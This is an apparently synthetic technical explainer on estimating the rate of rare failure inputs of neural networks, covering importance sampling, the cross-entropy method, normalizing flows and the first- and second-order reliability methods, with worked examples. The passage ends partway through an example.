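# Finding rare failure inputs of neural networks with importance sampling and active learning

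## What a rare failure is and why random testing misses it

A rare failure of a neural network is an input that makes the network behave unacceptably and that occurs so seldom in use that an ordinary test set will probably not contain one. Anyone deciding whether to release the network wants to know what such inputs look like and how often users will meet them. Structural engineers have the same problem with bridges and pressure vessels, because they learn very little from random trials of a structure that fails under only one in a million combinations of load and material weakness. They therefore steer their simulations towards failure and calculate its probability from the results. Researchers have applied these methods to image classifiers, driving systems and language models. In importance sampling, the tester draws failure-prone inputs more often than they naturally occur and weights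 each result to correct for this. In active learning, a surrogate (a model that is quick to run and fitted to past tests) guides the choice of the next test.

### Network, performance function, input distribution

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, set up the problem from a trained network, a function that scores its behaviour on an input, and a probability distribution over inputs. The *input distribution*, written p, is the distribution from which the tester assumes that inputs come. The *performance function*, written g, turns the network's behaviour on an input x into a single number, and zero or below means failure. The *failure set* contains every input x with g(x) ≤ 0. The *failure probability* P is the chance that an input drawn from p lies in that set:

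$$P = \int \mathbf{1}[g(x) \le 0]\; p(x)\, dx$$

The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral adds up the probability of all the failing inputs. P depends on both p and the network, so a value computed for one input distribution can be badly off when the inputs in deployment follow another, a problem known as distribution shift.

Take an image classifier under random noise. The network computes a score z_i(x) for each class i and outputs the class with the highest score. If c is its answer on the clean image, a natural performance function is the margin

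$$g(x) = z_c(x) - \max_{i \ne c} z_i(x)$$

which falls to zero when some other class draws level with c. For p, Webb and colleagues used uniform noise that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. P is then the share of noise patterns that change the label.

In a simulated drive, the input is a whole sequence of disturbances, such as the braking of the car in front and the sensor errors at each moment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the miss distance as a common choice of g for collision avoidance. This is the smallest gap between the two vehicles over the whole run, and it reaches zero when they touch. The same idea works for more complicated requirements. The survey defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.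 One can compute the larger of (horizontal gap − 500) and (vertical gap − 100) at each instant and let g be the smallest value along the flight.

A graded score is much more useful to a tester than a pass or fail. Two drives may both end without a crash, but if the closest gap was thirty metres in one and thirty centimetres in the other, the tester can look for failures near the second. Most methods borrowed from engineering depend on a graded score.

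### The engineer's terms

*Deep Inverse Rosenblatt Transport for Structural Reliability Analysis* (2025) lists the uncertain inputs in structural reliability as loads, material properties and geometric tolerances. The mathematics is otherwise the same. In *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) write a system's probability of failure as the integral above. The terms and the sign differ. Webb and colleagues count values of zero or above as failures, so their function is −g.

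| Structural reliability | Machine learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Joint density of the uncertain parameters | Input model | Input distribution, p |
| Limit-state function | Property function, margin, cost function | Performance function, g |
| Failure domain | Set of counterexamples or adversarial examples | Failure set |
| Probability of failure | Violation probability | Failure probability, P |
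| Design point | Most-likely failure | The most probable failing input |
| Metamodel | Surrogate | A cheap stand-in for g |
| Subset simulation | Multi-level splitting | A rare probability as a product of larger ones |

### What plain random sampling costs

An example with a known answer helps check the formulas. Suppose the input is one number x drawn from the standard normal distribution and the system fails when x > 4, so g(x) = 4 − x. Tables of the normal distribution give P = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one failure in 31,600 draws.

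A tester who did not know this could draw N inputs from p, run each one and report the fraction that failed. This is plain Monte Carlo sampling. The estimate is right on average, and the trouble lies in its scatter. Each test yields 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its variance is P(1 − P). What matters for a small quantity is the error relative to P itself, so one divides by P²:

$$\frac{P(1-P)}{P^2} = \frac{1-P}{P}$$

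This is the relative variance per test. Averaging over N independent tests divides it by N, and the square root of the result is the typical relative error. For an error of 10% the relative variance has to come down to 0.01, which requires

$$N = \frac{100\,(1-P)}{P}$$

Estimating a failure probability of P = 10⁻⁶ by random testing takes about 10⁸ tests, and the normal example needs about 3.2 million. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) give the same result in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, as a rule of thumb that a probability near 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples. The tester has to observe roughly a hundred failures whatever their rate, so when failures are rare, nearly all of the effort goes into tests that pass.

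Random testing can miss failures even with billions of samples. Webb and colleagues studied a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Of the 500 properties it should satisfy, it can violate 172. They drew ten billion random inputs for each property but found no violations for eight of the 172. They also tried splitting, which approaches a rare event through a series of easier thresholds. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds, compared with three minutes for the random draws.

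### What a clean test record allows

Suppose that n tests produce no failure at all. The fraction that failed is zero, but P need not be. If the true rate is P, the chance of n clean independent tests is (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for P gives the largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a record:

$$P_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no major vascular injuries. Depending on the series, these records were compatible with a risk of anything from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

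After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3,000 failures on average. People query language models billions of times every day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). For this reason, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information after release. The true failure rate may also be far below the bound. In the normal example, 10,000 random draws have a 73% chance of containing no failures, and the tester could then conclude only that P is below 3 in 10,000, about nine times its real value.

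*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, states that these bounds hold only if the tests are independent and come from the operating distribution, so a million near-copies of one prompt do not count as a million tests.

A clean record on an ordinary benchmark can settle questions about common failures, but rarer ones call for special methods such as importance sampling and active learning. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from a security vendor's research lab, calculates how far a clean result on 520 harmful prompts should move someone who is undecided between two harm rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the odds shift towards the lower one by a factor of about 14. The factor falls to 1.3 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and to 1.003, almost no shift, for rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%.

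### Three goals that are easily confused

Engineers of autonomous systems call the search for a single failing input *falsification*. Any failing input will do, however improbable, and minimising g with an optimiser is often the quickest way to find one. Corso and colleagues treat the search for the most probable failing input as a separate task, but that search also ends with a single input. A failing input proves that the system can fail and gives the developer something to repair. It does not give the failure rate, because the search did not draw its inputs from p. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about searches for extreme behaviour in language models.

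An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how often it would have succeeded against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If it would have succeeded equally often against both, its failure is not evidence either way. In Kaur's illustration, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against the unsafe system and 10% of the time against the safe one, so one failed attempt shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the system being safe. With a fixed benchmark, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to shift the odds as much, if the unsafe system's harm rate is 0.1% and the safe system's is 0.05%.

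A falsifier is a poor tool for finding every kind of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such methods tend to settle on one failure, often the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. The tester also has to decide when to stop. For this, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the probability that the next test will show a new kind of failure. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests have turned up five kinds of failure once each and several others repeatedly, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 5 in 10,000. Li and colleagues build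 on this idea to give an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop. Someone still has to define what makes two failures the same kind. One practical definition they suggest is that a failure is new if none of the fixes already in place would have prevented it.

*Estimating the total probability.* The total probability of failure, P, is the figure that matters for acceptance and certification. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) claims, roughly, that a method that maps out the failing inputs to estimate P will also find single failures and the most likely one. That is reasonable, but it does not extend to finding every kind of failure. Suppose a network fails in two unrelated ways, with probabilities 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸. A tester can overlook the rarer one and still get P right to within 0.1%,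 even if the rarer one is the one that kills people. If the tester finds only the rarer one, the estimate of P will be a thousand times too low, and the sampled results may give no sign of the error.

### How formal verification differs

Formal verification determines whether the failure set contains any input in a given region. The verifier works from a mathematical model of the network, covers every input in the region, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. It doesn't use an input distribution. A successful proof is stronger than any sampling result, because sampling can only put an upper bound on P.

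Proving that a network has no failures can take a lot of computation. Webb and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network is unlikely to exist. Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such proofs. The result can also be uninformative, because knowing that a counterexample exists doesn't distinguish a network that mislabels one noise pattern in a billion from one that mislabels half of them. Webb and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is impossible to achieve in most applications, and that a manufacturer needs to know whether the risk is below an acceptable level.

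Webb and colleagues' argument assumes that inputs are drawn at random. They concede that when an attacker chooses the inputs, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common failing inputs are. Failing inputs can exist even when the failure probability P is exactly zero, for instance as isolated points in a continuous space. Random noise will never hit these points, but an attacker might find them.

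### The price of one test

How much effort a tester should put into choosing inputs depends on how long each test takes. For a small network, one test is one forward pass (a single computation of the output from the input), and the ten billion passes per property in the trajectory experiment took three minutes. With an image classifier of about two million parameters, Webb and colleagues ran five million samples in roughly an hour. At that speed, the 10⁸ tests for P = 10⁻⁶ would take twenty hours, which is tedious but possible.

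Monteiro and colleagues mention engineering simulations that need up to several days of processor time per run. At one day per run, 10⁸ runs would take about 270,000 years of processor time. Human labelling is also slow. A person labelling one output a minute without pause would need 190 years to label 10⁸ outputs.

This difference in the time each test takes largely determines which method is practical. In the trajectory experiment, splitting moved 10,000 samples through 1,000 random steps at each threshold, which required ten million forward passes per threshold. That many runs would be impractical with a day-long simulation, whereas spending an hour fitting a surrogate is worthwhile if it saves one run. Language models fall somewhere in between, because each test involves generating an answer, sometimes a long one, and then deciding whether it was harmful. Li and colleagues reduce the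 work in the second step by having another language model do part of the labelling, with enough human labels to preserve the statistical guarantee.

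## How importance sampling finds failures and corrects the count

A tester using importance sampling draws inputs from a *proposal distribution*, q, under which failures are common, and then corrects the failure count.

### The estimator

The tester draws N inputs x₁, …, x_N from q, runs the network on each, and computes

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\le 0]\; w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

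The ratio w is the *importance weight*. If q produces some failing input a thousand times as often as p does, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. To see that the correction is exact on average, one takes the expected value of a single term under q:

$$\int \mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]\,p(x)\,dx = P$$

The proposal q cancels in the expectation, so the estimator is unbiased as long as q is positive on every failing input that can occur under p. If q is zero on some of those inputs, the tester will never draw them, and the estimate will leave out their probability. The proposal may be zero on safe inputs.

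The tester must also be able to compute both densities at every sampled input. This is easy for pixel noise and for a simulator where the tester specified the disturbances. It is much harder for photographs, because nobody has a formula for the density of natural images.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible q is the input distribution restricted to the failure set and rescaled so that it adds up to one:

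$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbf{1}[g(x)\le 0]\;p(x)}{P}$$

Every draw from q* is a failure with weight P, so a single test would give P exactly.

Testers cannot use q* directly, because its formula contains P, the number they are trying to find. In *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) point out that q* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the failure indicator as the likelihood and P as the normalising constant. Statisticians can sample from a posterior without knowing its constant, but they need the constant to calculate the weights.

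A q close to the ideal can still greatly reduce the number of tests. In the earlier example, where x is standard normal and the system fails when x > 4, suppose the tester knew exactly where failure begins and drew from an exponential distribution starting there, with density 4e^{−4(x−4)}. The relative variance per test would be about 0.01, so a single test would typically come within 10% of P. Plain sampling needs 3.2 million tests for the same accuracy. Testers rarely know the boundary so well, so most of the work in importance sampling goes into finding a reasonable q.

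### Scarcity and dispersion

What makes one proposal better than another? Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the proposal's failure rate, meaning the chance that a draw from q fails, and let q_F be the distribution of the draws that do fail. The relative variance per test is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_q\big(\mathbf{1}[g\le 0]\,w\big)}{P^2} = \underbrace{\frac{1-r}{r}}_{\text{event scarcity}} + \underbrace{\frac{\chi^2}{r}}_{\text{weight dispersion}}$$

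where χ² is the average of (q*/q_F − 1)² over the failing draws.

The scarcity term depends only on how often the proposal hits the failure set. With q = p, the rate r is P and χ² is zero, which gives the (1 − P)/P of plain sampling. The dispersion term measures how unevenly q amplifies the failures. It is zero if q makes every failing input more likely by the same factor, and it grows as these factors become more unequal. Yang and colleagues say a proposal has good *coverage* if each part of the failure set receives the same share of the failing draws as it would under p.

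For the normal example, take q to be a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, written N(4,1). Its centre is the design point, the most probable failing input. Half of the draws fail, so the scarcity term is 1. The weight works out as

$$w(x) = e^{\,8-4x}$$

which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and 55 times smaller at x = 5. The proposal sends too many draws far past the boundary, where p has little probability, and this raises χ² to about 1.76. The dispersion term is 3.5 and the total is 4.5, compared with 31,600 for plain sampling. About 450 draws are enough for a 10% error, roughly one seven-thousandth of what random testing would need.

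### When the proposal misses a region

If the system also fails when x < −4, the true failure probability doubles by symmetry to 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal N(4,1) has positive density on the whole line, so the estimator is still unbiased. But each draw lands below −4 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so 450 draws will almost certainly all miss that region. The tester gets an estimate near 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%. Ten more runs of the whole procedure would give similar estimates, so repetition would not reveal the missed failures.

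The estimator is still unbiased in theory because a draw at −4, though very unlikely, would carry a weight of about 26 billion. Averaged over an extremely large number of repetitions, such draws would make up the missing half. The true relative variance is about 10¹⁵, but the value estimated from the samples is 4.5. Plain sampling would do far better here, finding about fifty failures on each side in 1.6 million tests.

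Practitioners usually check their weights with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of samples if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the 225 or so failing draws in the example, it is about 80, which seems adequate. But it would be about 80 even if the system also failed below −4, because the tester has drawn no inputs there and the formula includes only the weights of drawn inputs. Yang and colleagues note more generally that unseen ways of failing can make χ² arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

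The effective sample size also depends on which weights go into the formula. When computed over all draws, including safe ones, it measures how far q has moved from p. For N(4,1), the long-run ratio of effective to actual samples is then about one in nine million. It would be a mistake to reject N(4,1) because of that figure, since it is a very good proposal for the one-sided problem.

### The cross-entropy method

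A tester can place the proposal by hand in one dimension, but in most real problems the tester doesn't know where the failures are and has to move the proposal toward them through a series of trial distributions. The *cross-entropy method* is the standard way to do this. It starts from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters θ, such as all normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the ideal q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q*/q_θ) over draws from q*. Minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the average log-density that q_θ gives to failing inputs.

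At the outset there are no failing inputs to fit, so the method works through easier thresholds:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, which at the start can be p itself, and compute g for each.
2. Sort the batch by g and set a temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, say the worst 10%, lies at or below it. If that threshold has dropped below zero, use zero. The inputs at or below the threshold are the *elite samples*.
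3. Refit the proposal to the elite samples, giving each its importance weight p/q. For a normal distribution the new mean is the weighted average of the elite samples, and the new covariance is their weighted covariance.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero. After the last refit, draw a fresh batch and compute the estimate with the true failure condition.

In the one-sided normal example, with the standard deviation fixed at 1 and an elite share of 10%, large batches lead to these values:

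| Round | Proposal mean | Draws that fail | Elite threshold | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | x > 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2% | x > 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | x > 4 | 4.23 |

After three rounds, the proposal is N(4.23, 1), and 59% of draws from it fail. The relative variance is again about 4.5. With batches of 1,000, the search takes 3,000 tests and the final estimate takes another 450.

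The weights in the refit are easy to leave out, and some versions of the method do so on purpose. *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) refits the mean and covariance to the elite samples with equal weight, because optimisation only aims to find the lowest value of g. In the example, an unweighted refit with a fixed spread would never stop moving the proposal outward, because the average of the elite samples always lies beyond the current mean. The proposal would move past the failures that contribute most to P and on to ever less probable ones. This is suitable for falsification, but for estimating P it gives poor coverage near the boundary, where most of the failure probability lies.

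*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a deep-learning driving policy in simulated motorway traffic. The inputs were the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and the parameters of a learned model of the other drivers' behaviour. The input distribution came from US Department of Transportation recordings of real traffic, and the safety score was the shortest time to collision during the run. The learned proposal produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling.

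That gain is useful but much smaller than the factor of 7,000 in the one-dimensional example. It also describes only the scarcity term, since a count of extra failures leaves out how unequal their weights are. The search space was high-dimensional, and the team had to constrain it to keep the weights numerically stable. Every dangerous run also comes with its density under ordinary traffic, so engineers can begin with the failures that drivers are most likely to meet.

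The method also wastes tests. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022) notes that the final estimate typically ignores the samples drawn during the search, however much computation they took. In each round, nine-tenths of the batch also has no influence on the refit. Uribe and colleagues use an improved version that replaces the hard threshold with a smooth function of g, so that near misses count a little and every sample contributes.

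### Mixtures and normalizing flows

A single bell-shaped proposal suits a failure set with a single centre. For the two-sided example, the obvious choice is an equal mixture of N(4,1) and N(−4,1). Its relative variance is 4.5, the same as in the one-sided problem, so 450 draws are again enough. A single normal can also cover both sides if it is wide enough. Centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 4.2, it has a relative variance of about 17.5, so the tester needs about 1,750 draws. In one dimension this increase is modest, and the tester doesn't have to know where the failures are.

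Real failure sets can be curved, thin or broken into pieces, and a mixture of normals may need many components to follow them. A *normalizing flow* is a more flexible family. It is a neural network that transforms draws z from a simple distribution q₀ into inputs x = f(z), built so that every step can be undone. Because f is invertible, the density of the result has an exact formula:

$$q(x) = q_0\big(f^{-1}(x)\big)\;\left|\det J_{f^{-1}}(x)\right|$$

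The determinant accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Many other generative networks can produce samples just as well, but they lack the computable density needed to calculate importance weights.

A flow trained to imitate failures tends to keep sampling near the first ones it finds. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, try to prevent this by using a mixture and adding a repulsion term to the training objective, which rewards each component for differing from the mixture as a whole. Each component is a normal distribution passed through one shared flow. The flow learns the overall shape of the failure set, and each normal can cover a different part of it. In each of 700 training rounds, the method draws 100 inputs, computes g for them, and adjusts the proposal towards a softened version of q*, in which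 a smooth score replaces the failure indicator. The softened boundary starts well outside the failure set, at g = 5, and moves in to zero. The method doesn't need gradients of g or any known failures to start from.

Their tests use mathematical functions with known or computable answers, not neural networks. The most informative test is a two-dimensional problem in which failure means |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, which gives four separate failure regions, one in each quadrant, with a total probability of 1.08 × 10⁻⁵. The relative error was 2% with four components and 49% with two. Drawing ten times as many inputs per round reduced the two-component error only to 38%. A tester who has never seen the failures does not know how many regions there are, and so may use too few components.

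On a strongly nonlinear benchmark with 100 input variables and a failure probability of 3.43 × 10⁻⁷, the estimates varied by 6% from run to run. The variation was 12% for REIN, an earlier method based on normalizing flows, and 23% for subset simulation. Each run used 72,000 evaluations of g, including 2,000 for the final estimate. Plain sampling would need about 800 million evaluations for the same precision. With 300 variables, the variation rose to 13%, no better than REIN's.

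The missed-region problem also appeared in a less artificial benchmark, where the inputs follow a funnel-shaped distribution in which one variable controls the spread of all the others. With 51 variables, the true failure probability was 1.37 × 10⁻⁵. Helal and Elvira's method averaged 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ with a scatter of 7%. REIN averaged 3.03 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value, but its scatter was only 3%, so judging by consistency alone would favor the less accurate method. The exact size of REIN's error is uncertain because the logarithmic error listed for it (6.05) is four times what its average estimate implies, but both figures indicate a large error. Helal and Elvira likewise attribute the result to stable sampling of the wrong part of the failure region.

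### Why weights collapse in high dimension

Widening the proposal was a cheap precaution in one dimension. In high dimension it is ruinous. Consider the 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, with independent standard normal noise on each, and a proposal that is correct in every respect except that its standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. For a single pixel, the mean squared weight is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2-1}} = \frac{1.21}{\sqrt{1.42}} \approx 1.0154$$

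A perfect match would give 1, so the loss is 1.5% per pixel. But the weight of the whole image is the product of the 784 pixel weights, so the factor for the image is 1.0154⁷⁸⁴, or about 160,000. The tester therefore needs about 160,000 draws to get as much information as one draw from a perfect match would give. For a proposal that is 10% too narrow, the factor is about four billion.

In 784 dimensions, standard normal noise and noise from the wider proposal hardly overlap, even though the two distributions have the same centre and similar formulas. Nearly all standard normal noise lies at a distance of about 28 from the origin, give or take 0.7, while noise from the wider proposal lies at about 30.8, give or take 0.8.

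A poor proposal raises the variance as much on pixels unrelated to the failure as on those that cause it. Suppose the network fails when the noise on one particular pixel exceeds 4, and the tester uses the excellent proposal N(4,1) for that pixel but proposals that are 10% too wide for the other 783. The relative variance rises from 4.5 to about 870,000, nearly thirty times that of plain sampling, because the weight multiplies one ratio per pixel. Yang and colleagues face the same problem in language models, where the weight of a text multiplies one ratio per token.

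Learning the right width from data also takes many samples. A full covariance matrix for 784 variables has 307,720 separate entries. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* lists the number of samples needed to estimate the mean and covariance among the main obstacles to the cross-entropy method, even when a good proposal is already available. According to Uribe and colleagues, the method is still largely limited to low and moderate dimensions.

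Their solution is to fit the proposal q only along the few directions of the input space in which g varies most, and to keep p in all the others, where the ratio p/q is then exactly 1. Finding these directions requires gradients of g, which are unavailable for many engineering simulators but take little compute for neural networks. The approach works only if g varies mainly along a few directions. Helal and Elvira's benchmark with 300 variables has this structure, since failure depends on just four linear combinations of the inputs. A classifier's response to pixel noise may well depend on many more, so success on that benchmark is weak evidence that the method would work on images.

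### Keeping a share of the input distribution

A partial remedy for bad weights is to go on drawing a fixed share of the inputs from p. Tim Hesterberg, a statistician, described such *defensive mixtures* in 1995. With a share ε, the proposal becomes

$$q_\varepsilon(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(x) + \varepsilon\,p(x)$$

Since q_ε is never smaller than εp, no weight can exceed 1/ε. The relative variance per test therefore cannot exceed 1/(εP) − 1, which is about what plain sampling would give with only a fraction ε of the tests. With ε = 0.1, the relative variance in the pixel example falls from 870,000 to at most 316,000. If the original proposal was already good, using q_ε instead raises the relative variance only slightly, from 4.5 to 5.1 in the one-sided example.

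In the two-sided example, mixing 10% of p into the proposal reduces the true relative variance from 10¹⁵ to about 79,000, which is still five times that of plain sampling. The typical result does not improve, because only about 45 of 450 draws come from p, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is 0.14%. In nearly every run, the tester still gets half the true probability with a small apparent error. In the rare run that hits the missing region, the single failure there has a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 0.02. This is some 350 times too high, but the tester at least learns that something is wrong.

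Helal and Elvira also mix in a defensive distribution, a broad, heavy-tailed Cauchy, but only during training, to help the flow discover new regions. It makes up 30–50% of the draws at first and 5–15% at the end. They compute the final estimate from samples of the learned mixture alone, so nothing limits how large the importance weights can get.

For a region that no proposal has found, the draws from p are a small random test, so the rule of three applies. If 45 draws contain no failures, they rule out, at 95% confidence, only a missed region with a probability above about 6%.

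## Starting from the most likely failure

In the one-dimensional example, the tester could centre the proposal on x = 4 because failure was known to begin there. With hundreds of dimensions, the tester has to search for the corresponding point, called the design point. Structural engineers also use this point to estimate P without sampling. The search is unusually easy for neural networks because, under Gaussian noise, the design point is the smallest adversarial perturbation, meaning the smallest change to an input that makes the network fail.

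### Putting all inputs on one scale

Before looking for the nearest failing input, an engineer needs a common unit of distance, since one input may be a load and another a length. The usual solution is to convert every input to a standard normal variable. If F(x) is the chance that the input takes a value of x or less, and Φ is the same function for the standard normal distribution, the converted input is

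$$u = \Phi^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

For Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation σ, this reduces to u = x/σ. For noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, 95% of the distribution lies below 0.9ε, so 0.9ε becomes u = 1.645. If the inputs depend on one another, the engineer converts them one at a time, using each input's distribution given the ones before it. The conversion doesn't change the failure probability, because it only relabels the inputs.

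The density of n independent standard normal variables is

$$\varphi_n(u) = (2\pi)^{-n/2}\, e^{-\|u\|^2/2}$$

After the inputs are converted to standard normal variables, their probability density depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it. The most probable failing input, called the design point u*, is therefore the one nearest the origin. Its distance from the origin is the *reliability index*, β. If the original noise is uniform, all permitted noise patterns are equally likely, so a unique most probable failure exists only after the conversion.

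### The first-order method

The *first-order reliability method* (FORM) replaces the failure boundary with a plane through the design point. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) calls it a standard solution in structural reliability, mainly because it requires little computation.

To find the design point, the engineer starts from a trial point u_k, computes g and its gradient there, and pretends that g is linear. The next trial point is the point nearest the origin on the plane where this linear version of g equals zero:

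$$u_{k+1} = \frac{\nabla g(u_k)\cdot u_k - g(u_k)}{\|\nabla g(u_k)\|^2}\;\nabla g(u_k)$$

The engineer repeats the step until the point stops moving. This procedure is the Hasofer–Lind–Rackwitz–Fiessler algorithm, which the Technical University of Munich's software collection *Reliability Analysis Tools* uses for the search.

At the design point, the gradient of g points straight back to the origin. If it pointed anywhere else, one could slide along the boundary to a nearer failing point. Writing α = u*/β for the direction of the design point, the linear version of g is therefore zero or below exactly when α·u ≥ β. The squares of the components of α add up to 1, so α·u is itself a standard normal variable, and

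$$P \approx \Phi(-\beta)$$

With β = 4 this gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The method also produces importance factors, the squared components of α, which indicate how much each input contributes to the failure. For an image, they would form a map of each pixel's contribution.

If the boundary is flat, the formula is exact in any number of dimensions. *Adaptive design of experiment via normalizing flows for failure probability estimation* (2023) notes that the method may fail when the system is nonlinear or has several failure regions. The error can be serious even with only two inputs. In a structural example from *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022), the search used 122 evaluations of g and stopped at a point 4.38 from the origin, which gives P = 5.9 × 10⁻⁶. The correct value was 2.557 × 10⁻⁵, more than four times as high. Importance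 sampling with a wide normal proposal found the correct value but took 5,000 evaluations.

### The curvature correction

The *second-order reliability method* (SORM) allows the boundary to bend. Rotate the axes so that the design point lies on the first one, and let v₂, …, v_n be the other coordinates. Near the design point the boundary is then approximately

$$u_1 = \beta + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=2}^{n} \kappa_i v_i^2$$

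where κ_i is the curvature in direction i. A positive curvature bends the boundary away from the origin and shrinks the failure set, while a negative one bends it towards the origin and enlarges it.

For given values of the v_i, the chance of failure is Φ(−β − t), where t is the sum in the formula including its factor of ½. If t is small, this is about Φ(−β)e^{−βt}. Averaging over the v_i, which are standard normal, gives the usual SORM formula:

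$$P \approx \Phi(-\beta)\prod_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\beta\kappa_i}}$$

With two inputs, β = 4 and a curvature of −0.1, the correction raises the FORM estimate by 29%.

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are piecewise linear, so their failure boundaries consist of flat facets that meet at angles. At almost any design point the computed curvatures are therefore all zero, and SORM gives the same answer as FORM, however sharply the boundary turns at the next edge. The user guide to FERUM, another reliability package, also lists a point-fitting version of SORM, which fits the curved surface to points on the boundary some way from the design point and so could account for the edges.

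### The link with adversarial examples

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image. An adversarial perturbation of Euclidean length d then lies at a distance d/σ from the origin in standard normal units. The shortest perturbation that changes the label is therefore the design point, and

$$\beta = \frac{d_{\min}}{\sigma}$$

If σ = 0.1 and the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.4, β is 4 and FORM gives a failure probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Typical noise on a 28 × 28 image has length 2.8, seven times that of this perturbation, but it almost never changes the label because it is spread over all 784 dimensions. Its component in the one harmful direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and would have to reach 0.4 to change the label.

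The search needs gradients of g, which automatic differentiation supplies for neural networks. Tit, Furon and Rousset point this out in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, and their estimator uses these gradients in a form of staged sampling. Thales Group's *Statistical Reliability ML*, a package for PyTorch networks, offers FORM and importance sampling, and can search for the most probable failure point with ready-made adversarial attacks.

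Finding the design point requires an attack that minimises the length of the perturbation, whereas many attacks return any failing input within a fixed limit on perturbation size. Even a minimising attack may stop at a failing input that is not the nearest, so its result gives only an upper bound on β. If the attack returned a perturbation of length 0.5 in the example instead of 0.4, FORM would put P at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. A classifier of handwritten digits has nine wrong answers for every image, and the nearest failure may be different for each, so it is sensible to run a separate attack towards each wrong class.

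### An example where the design point misleads

FORM can fail completely even when the search finds the exact design point. Take 784 standard normal inputs and the performance function

$$g(u) = 4 - u_1 - 0.005\sum_{i=2}^{784} u_i^2$$

The nearest failing input to the origin is u₁ = 4 with all the others at zero. Moving any other input away from zero lowers the u₁ needed for failure but still increases the total distance. So β = 4, and FORM estimates the failure probability as 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

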